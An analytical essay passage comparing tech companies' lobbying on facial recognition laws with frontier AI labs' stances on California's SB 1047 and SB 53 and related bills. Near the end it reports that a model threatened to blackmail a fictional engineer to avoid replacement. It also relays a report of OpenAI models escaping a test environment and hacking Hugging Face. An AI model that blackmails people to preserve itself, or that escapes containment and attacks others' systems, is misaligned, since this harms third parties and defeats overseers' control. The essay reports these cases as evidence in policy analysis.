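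Companies can also have influence before anyone drafts a bill, by shaping what legislators take for granted. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) describes a way to look for this, based on coding six Senate hearings on AI for the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. A similar study of facial recognition hearings could check Spivack's claim, for instance by counting how often legislators treated use of the technology as settled.

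### The case for backing a modest law

The best argument for the firms is that a safeguards law is stricter than no law, which was usually the real alternative. The law firm Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) called Washington's act one of the country's most comprehensive facial recognition laws. The Association of Washington Cities reported that city governments, which would have to comply, called the bill "cumbersome" while it was in the Senate. The Security Industry Association, an opponent, also read the final law as a real limit, and its *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* (2020) said that the limit on live identification appeared to cover even a single recognition.

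Bans can be hard to keep. Virginia replaced its near-ban after a year, and California let its body camera ban expire, though Maine's law and several city bans have lasted.

### The case against

The best argument against a weak law is that it makes the technology legitimate and ends the debate over whether to use it. An opponent of Washington's 2020 bill told legislators that the industry wanted a "façade of responsibility" to avoid that debate.

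The ACLU of Washington went further and disputed that a law with safeguards is always stricter than no law. It argued that the first version of the bill undermined privacy protections already in the state constitution. The group did not explain how in its post, but the general point is sound. Without a statute, courts may still find a use unconstitutional, and a statute that permits the use gives agencies a law to cite in its defense. California's AB 2261 is a clearer example, since as introduced it would have canceled city bans.

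The main disagreement is over whether a modest law ends the debate, and the history of Medicare offers evidence for both sides. The small program of 1960 failed to stop demand for a larger one. But in 1965 Wilbur Mills, a conservative Democrat who chaired the key House committee, made Medicare much bigger than its sponsors had proposed, and Broockman thinks this created a lasting barrier to insurance for everyone. If so, a fairly good compromise is a bigger threat to opponents of facial recognition than a weak one, because it satisfies more people.

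Rejecting weak bills had mixed results in American states too. Maryland rejected a safeguards bill in 2020 and passed a stricter law on police use four years later, so opposing the weak bill only delayed regulation. California also rejected a safeguards bill and still had no statewide rules on police use in 2024.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal documents would help most in explaining why firms backed different rules. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* drew on confidential Amazon papers that described victories over privacy bills in 25 states. One involved Washington's 2017 law on biometric data. According to the papers, Amazon had won so many exemptions and amendments that the law had "little, if any" impact. Amazon replied that the story relied on early, incomplete drafts, Business Insider reported.

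If the papers are accurate, Amazon weakened a biometric law in its home state two years before it published guidelines for a national one. The Lincoln Daily News reported that Representative Jan Schakowsky accused the company of blocking privacy laws while "claiming to support" them. Amazon took no public position on any of the main federal facial recognition bills, which weakens a defense it could offer, that it opposed a patchwork of state laws and wanted a federal one.

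No comparable papers from Microsoft are public. The next best evidence would be its position on amendments that made a bill stricter against its own interests. The best example is Representative Entenman's 2020 floor version, which included rules for businesses and a right to sue, but Microsoft left no recorded position on it.

The conference committee's final changes removed the shop notices that Smith had asked for. An email from Microsoft asking the committee to keep the notices would be good evidence that the company believed in Smith's proposals, while an email asking it to delete them would be hard to reconcile with those proposals.

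## Applying the same steps to frontier AI companies

Since 2023, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier labs, have called for regulation much as Microsoft did in 2018. Their record on bills is shorter than the facial recognition vendors', but parts of it are easier to interpret because some labs wrote to legislators under headings such as "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" or "OPPOSE." The most useful case is California, where Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote a strict bill on frontier models in 2024 and a milder one in 2025.

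### What the labs asked for

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the strongest request when he testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. PBS (2023) reported that he wanted a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with the authority to "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards." A lab that failed the standards would have lost the right to offer its product, which is much stricter than anything Microsoft, Amazon or IBM had asked for on facial recognition.

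Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models in the same month. Google preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. Elon Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded his lab, xAI, later that year. Meta told Wiener in 2024 that it shared his goal of "safe and responsible development," which is too general to list as a demand.

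By mid-2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had voluntary written policies for testing new models for dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such a policy. A law that required one would therefore have meant little extra work for these labs, just as a testing clause meant little extra work for Microsoft, which already sold its service through an open interface.

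### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) heard it on June 18, the bill covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of that number of operations, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

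The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol before training, and be able to shut the model down
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
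- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- from 2028, get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors and could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027. The Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

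The proposal came fairly close to a licensing regime, although the staff insisted it was not one. A lab would have needed a certificate from a private auditor before releasing a model. Altman and Smith had asked for a requirement at least as strict, but administered by the federal government.

One industry objection made the bill stricter. An earlier version exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers cannot test a model before it exists. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which left every covered model subject to the rules.

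### The letters against it

The staff's list for the June hearing includes no frontier labs. Most of the opponents were trade associations, including TechNet, which has Google as a member. As in Washington State, someone who checked only this list would have missed the best-known companies.

In a June letter to Wiener, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic duties for open-source providers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) lists Microsoft among the opponents but doesn't quote its reasons. All three companies wrote before the bill changed substantially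 in mid-August, so their grade of "oppose" applies to the earlier versions.

Meta's point about open source deserves a serious answer because anyone can download its Llama models, and Meta can't control what people do with their copies. The committee had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, but Meta could still have worried about liability for misuse. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which promote open software and open AI models, told Wiener on August 8 that they supported his goals but feared harm to the open-source community.

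Other claims were weaker. Startup founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, and The Markup traced the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing.

### Anthropic's list and the August amendments

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, who had voted against California's facial recognition bill in 2020. Anthropic said it did not support SB 1047 as it stood and listed the changes that would win its support.

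Its main argument was that safety testing was too young a science for the state to set standards. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own policy, and they still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience building models would probably do worse.

Anthropic proposed a different design, in which each large developer would publish a safety plan and decide for itself what to put in it. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a plan was missing, statements about a plan were false, or a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that this was fair because a lab can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop.

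The weakness of this design is that the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the company's value. A lab that stood to lose everything anyway, for instance because it was running out of money, would have little reason to fear larger damages. A rule that applies before the harm avoids this problem but has the one Anthropic described.

Wiener amended the bill on August 15. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes listed in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, and with Anthropic's later account of what remained.

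| Anthropic's request | Amended bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Let the quality of a safety plan help decide whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
| Publish safety plans instead of filing them with the division | Yes, with copies to the Attorney General |
| Drop the rule that prices for computing and AI models be uniform | Yes |
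| Drop the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Exempt people who spend less than $10 million adapting an existing model | Yes |
| Stop using deletion of a model as a remedy | Yes, the bill no longer names it |
| Limit enforcement before harm | Mostly, but the Attorney General could still seek court orders |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Partly |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | No |
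| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |

The amendments seem to have been more lenient than Anthropic had asked on one point. According to Calvin, a developer would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, whereas Anthropic had been willing to let the state punish a lab for lying about its safety plan even if nobody was in danger.

The amendments also added something Anthropic had not requested, a power for the state to write binding rules for auditors.

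### Two letters on August 21

Six days later, two rival labs wrote about the same amended text and took different sides.

Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original," which fairly summarizes the table. It believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. It most valued the duty to be honest about safety plans, and it still worried about the auditing rules and the short deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign, so its position belongs between neutral and support. In its July letter, Anthropic had committed to support the bill only if it got everything on its list, so this was a better result for the bill than that letter promised.

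OpenAI's (2024) letter to Wiener was headed "OPPOSE." Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier models raise questions of national security, which federal agencies are best equipped to handle. He warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that OpenAI did not criticize "a single provision of the bill." Wiener was nearly right, although Kwon did object to having state bodies enforce rules about weapons. Kwon proposed no change to the wording, and no amendment would have satisfied OpenAI, because it objected to California passing the law at all.

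Kwon also listed the federal measures that OpenAI supported. These were President Biden's executive order on AI and three bills, one to back the new US AI Safety Institute, one to give researchers access to computing power, and one on AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the three bills would have required OpenAI to get a license, run a test or report anything. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency 15 months earlier, but Kwon's letter neither endorsed a bill to create one nor said that no such bill existed yet.

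The two labs agreed that a federal law would be better but disagreed about whether to wait for one. Anthropic wrote that Congress would probably not act in time. The history of facial recognition supports that forecast, since Congress had still not passed a law on it seven years after Smith first called for one.

Five days after these letters, Musk posted that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, calling it a tough decision and citing the risk to the public (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). This is the clearest case of a lab's owner backing a binding bill that rival labs opposed. His own company, xAI, would have had to comply because it had just opened a large computing center in Memphis to train its models. He had also sued OpenAI twice, so he had reasons to welcome rules that bound it. His position is consistent with both conviction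 and a wish to raise rivals' costs. The entry for xAI should note that he spoke for himself and not in a company letter.

### A veto for other reasons

The Assembly passed Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill 49 to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate gave its final approval on August 29, and Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Wiener said in Fortune (2024) that powerful companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers."

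Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he rejected the company's main reason. In his veto message, he disagreed with those who thought California had no role in the national security side of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. As in the facial recognition cases, the match between what a company asked for and what a governor did is therefore weak evidence of influence.

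### SB 53 and Anthropic's endorsement

Newsom then appointed a working group of academics to advise on a replacement. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener used its recommendations in Senate Bill 53.

The table compares the 2024 bill with SB 53 as amended on September 5, 2025, drawing mostly on the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

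| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million | Above $10^{26}$ operations; the main duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must reflect reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer describes its own approach, then must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No rule |
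| Outside audits | Required | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For the smallest company subject to the main duties of SB 53, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. In response to opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, though the working group had stressed independent evaluation. They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed contractors, including outside testers hired by labs, from the whistleblower protections. They also added a clause canceling local rules on frontier models. Unlike the clause in California's 2020 facial recognition bill, this one probably didn't remove any protections, because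 cities are much less likely to regulate AI training than their own police.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the amendments. Anthropic is the only frontier lab on the committee's list of supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI are not listed as supporters or opponents. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, opposed the bill. TechNet, the state Chamber of Commerce and another industry association opposed it unless legislators amended it.

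Anthropic's endorsement meets the standard for "support" because the company asked California to pass the text. But the bill may have required little change from Anthropic, which wrote that it would formalize practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. The text also resembles what Anthropic had requested a year earlier in letting developers decide what their plans contain, giving them 15 days to report incidents and offering no protection for contractors.

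But SB 53 lacks the part of Anthropic's 2024 proposal that would have put pressure on a careless lab. In August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that publishing plans was not enough on its own, because companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It called harder incentives essential and suggested liability for catastrophes as one. SB 53 penalizes a lab for breaking its own plan but not for writing a weak one, and it adds no liability for a catastrophe.

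In its endorsement, Anthropic did ask for labs to disclose more about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that the September amendments had just taken away from the Attorney General. These requests are evidence that Anthropic acted out of conviction, but they would be stronger evidence if it had made them a condition of its support.

It also argued that without the bill, labs might cut back their safety programs to compete. Smith had made the same argument for a facial recognition law, and the same doubt about motive applies here.

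The trade associations' best objection, which Newsom had raised in his veto, was that the bill should cover models based on their risk rather than their developer's wealth. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a powerful model while it was still small. However, the industry had spent much of 2024 warning that SB 1047 would hurt startups, so it isn't clear that extending SB 53 to them would have won the associations' support. The associations also wanted lower penalties and 60 days to correct violations, which suggests that enforcement mattered more to them than scope.

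### What OpenAI and Meta did about SB 53

OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, about a month before the bill reached its final form. In his letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to accept other frameworks in place of its own. PYMNTS reported that he wanted the state to presume that a lab had complied if it signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He also wanted agreements with the federal government's AI testing center to count. In a public statement about the letter, OpenAI (2025) compared a patchwork of state rules to tangling the Space Race in state regulations on transistors.

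SB 53 met part of this request. It allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own rules if the federal one is at least as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. The committee's description includes no similar option for the European code. These documents do not show whether OpenAI was responsible for the clause.

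After Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the law as a path toward harmonization with the federal government, Tech Policy Press reported, and Meta called it "a positive step," according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Neither company had registered support while legislators were still considering the bill. Like the late endorsements of Medicare, these comments are weak evidence of whether the companies wanted the law.

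### New York, Brussels and Washington

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. Both bills required published safety plans and incident reports, but RAISE gave labs 72 hours to report incidents instead of 15 days, protected contractors who acted as whistleblowers, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators to cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the law after the penalties were cut. Their positions on the June version should be left blank unless a letter turns up.

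The EU's code of practice is a voluntary code, not a bill, that companies can use to show they meet the AI Act's binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI were still bound by the Act, so signing the code is weaker evidence than supporting a bill, and refusing to sign has smaller consequences than it appears to.

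In Washington, D.C., the main dispute was about preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws but no national rules to replace them. California's 2020 facial recognition bill, as introduced, would have had a similar effect on Oakland's ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision from the budget bill.

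OpenAI had asked the White House that March to shield labs from burdensome state laws if they worked with the federal government voluntarily. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year halt, saying that AI was moving too fast for it and that Congress had no national plan. Both companies have said they would prefer a national law to a patchwork, so that preference alone does not show whether a company would cancel state laws before a national one exists. Anthropic would not, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have cancelled them in return for voluntary cooperation.

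Campaign donations are another kind of evidence, though they show whom a donor wants in office rather than which clauses of a bill the donor would accept. Leading the Future, a political group that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million, favors a national framework over state rules. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave as a company and Brockman gave personally, so only Anthropic's donation belongs in a company's entry.

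### OpenAI changes course in 2026

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on August 25, 2026, that OpenAI was asking California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents. Three days later, OpenAI (2026) sent Newsom a letter supporting Senate Bill 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. Nair (2026) reported that on September 9 OpenAI endorsed that bill and three others awaiting Newsom's decision: Senate Bill 813, which requires independent assessments of AI risk; Assembly Bill 1405, which sets standards for AI auditors; and Assembly Bill 1864, which adds safeguards against biological threats.

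Supporting the children's bill did not conflict with OpenAI's earlier position, because Kwon had accepted in 2024 that states could pass narrow laws on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. The other three are different. Kwon had argued that states should leave risks such as biological weapons to federal agencies, and the bill OpenAI opposed that year required outside audits. Legislators had also removed audits from SB 53 to satisfy the industry.

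Nair attributes the change to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. This is plausible, because a company that has just had such an accident has better evidence of the danger and a stronger need to look responsible. The timing also fits OpenAI backing bills that could pass, because these had already reached the governor's desk. However, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the same stage after OpenAI opposed it, so an endorsement that late could still matter. Settling the question would require knowing how OpenAI treated the drafts of these bills in the spring, when legislators could still have made them stricter or weaker.

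### The positions side by side

The table covers the California bills, where the positions are easiest to date. A dash means that no reason is known.

| Company | Public demand | Bill and version | Position | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licenses for the most powerful systems | SB 1047, August 2024 amendments | Oppose | Regulation should be federal |
| OpenAI | One set of national standards | SB 53, August 2025 | None on the text; asked that other frameworks count | Avoids duplicate rules |
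| OpenAI | More regulation from California | SB 1119, August 2026 | Support | Builds on child safety measures it already backed |
| Anthropic | Published safety plans, with liability if they fail | SB 1047, July 2024 | Support if amended | Too prescriptive before any harm |
| Anthropic | Same | SB 1047, August 2024 amendments | Between neutral and support | Benefits probably exceed costs |
| Anthropic | Same | SB 53, September 5, 2025 | Support | Makes existing practice binding on all large labs |
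| Google | Regulation by existing agencies | SB 1047, before the August amendments | Oppose | Would drive AI development away |
| Meta | Nothing specific | SB 1047, June 2024 | Oppose | Standards don't exist; burden on open models |
| Meta | Nothing specific | SB 53, after signing | Praise | A step toward "balanced" regulation |
| Microsoft | Licenses for highly capable models | SB 1047, before the August amendments | Oppose | – |
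| xAI | Musk: regulate AI like other risky products | SB 1047, August 26, 2024 | Support, in Musk's own post | Risk to the public |

### Where the comparison holds

As with facial recognition, companies called for regulation more readily than they supported specific bills. OpenAI and Microsoft both asked for licensing in 2023, then opposed a bill a year later that did not go as far as licensing. Their defense that they had wanted a federal license has merit, but OpenAI's is weaker because the federal bills that Kwon listed were not binding.

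Enforcement also divided the sides in both fields. The labs rarely disputed in their letters that a developer should have a safety plan. The two sides argued about who may judge the plan, what enforcement is allowed before anyone is hurt, and how large the penalties should be. Legislators removed some of the enforcement provisions from both Washington's 2020 facial recognition bill and SB 53 late in the drafting.

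A company's position was again hard to separate from its existing practice. Microsoft supported a testing rule that it already met, and Anthropic supported publishing safety plans that it already published. Both endorsements still meant something, because the rules would have bound competitors and stopped each company from quietly abandoning its own practice. But they don't show whether either company would accept a rule that was expensive to follow.

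### Where it breaks down

Most facial recognition bills mainly restricted the vendors' customers, but SB 1047 and SB 53 put the duties on the frontier labs themselves. The lab writes the plan, files the reports and pays any penalties. A lab's endorsement is therefore better evidence of sincere support than a vendor's endorsement of a warrant rule for its customers. For the same reason, a lab's opposition is less surprising and deserves less suspicion.

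The harms of frontier AI are also less well documented. Legislators considering facial recognition bills could hear from people police had arrested after false matches, while the committee's staff supported SB 53 mainly with experiments. In one, MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic viruses or bacteria within an hour. In another, one of Anthropic's models threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer about to replace it. The staff acknowledged that experts disagree about the risk of AI escaping control, partly because the evidence is still limited. So a lab that asks for more research before a strict law has a better case than a facial recognition vendor had in 2020, although that case got weaker when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems.

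Critics of facial recognition disagreed mainly about whether to stop its use or allow it with safeguards, whereas AI experts split over whether there was a problem that called for a law like SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, supported SB 1047, while Li and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thought the bill was a step in the right direction but not enough.

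People who want a halt to AI development have generally backed the safeguards bills too. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter that called for a pause. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Washington's 2019 moratorium bill on facial recognition was also a ban that would lift once conditions were met. Yet the institute is listed as a supporter of SB 53, one of the mildest bills on the subject.

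The reason may lie in what each kind of law permits. The ACLU feared that agencies could cite Washington's facial recognition law as permission, but SB 53 permits nothing that was illegal before, since labs could already train any model they liked. A group that wants a ban therefore gives up little by supporting a duty to publish, and it may gain the incident reports it needs to argue for that ban. The ACLU's other objection to weak laws applies equally to AI, because a lab can still point to SB 53 as proof that the state has dealt with the matter.
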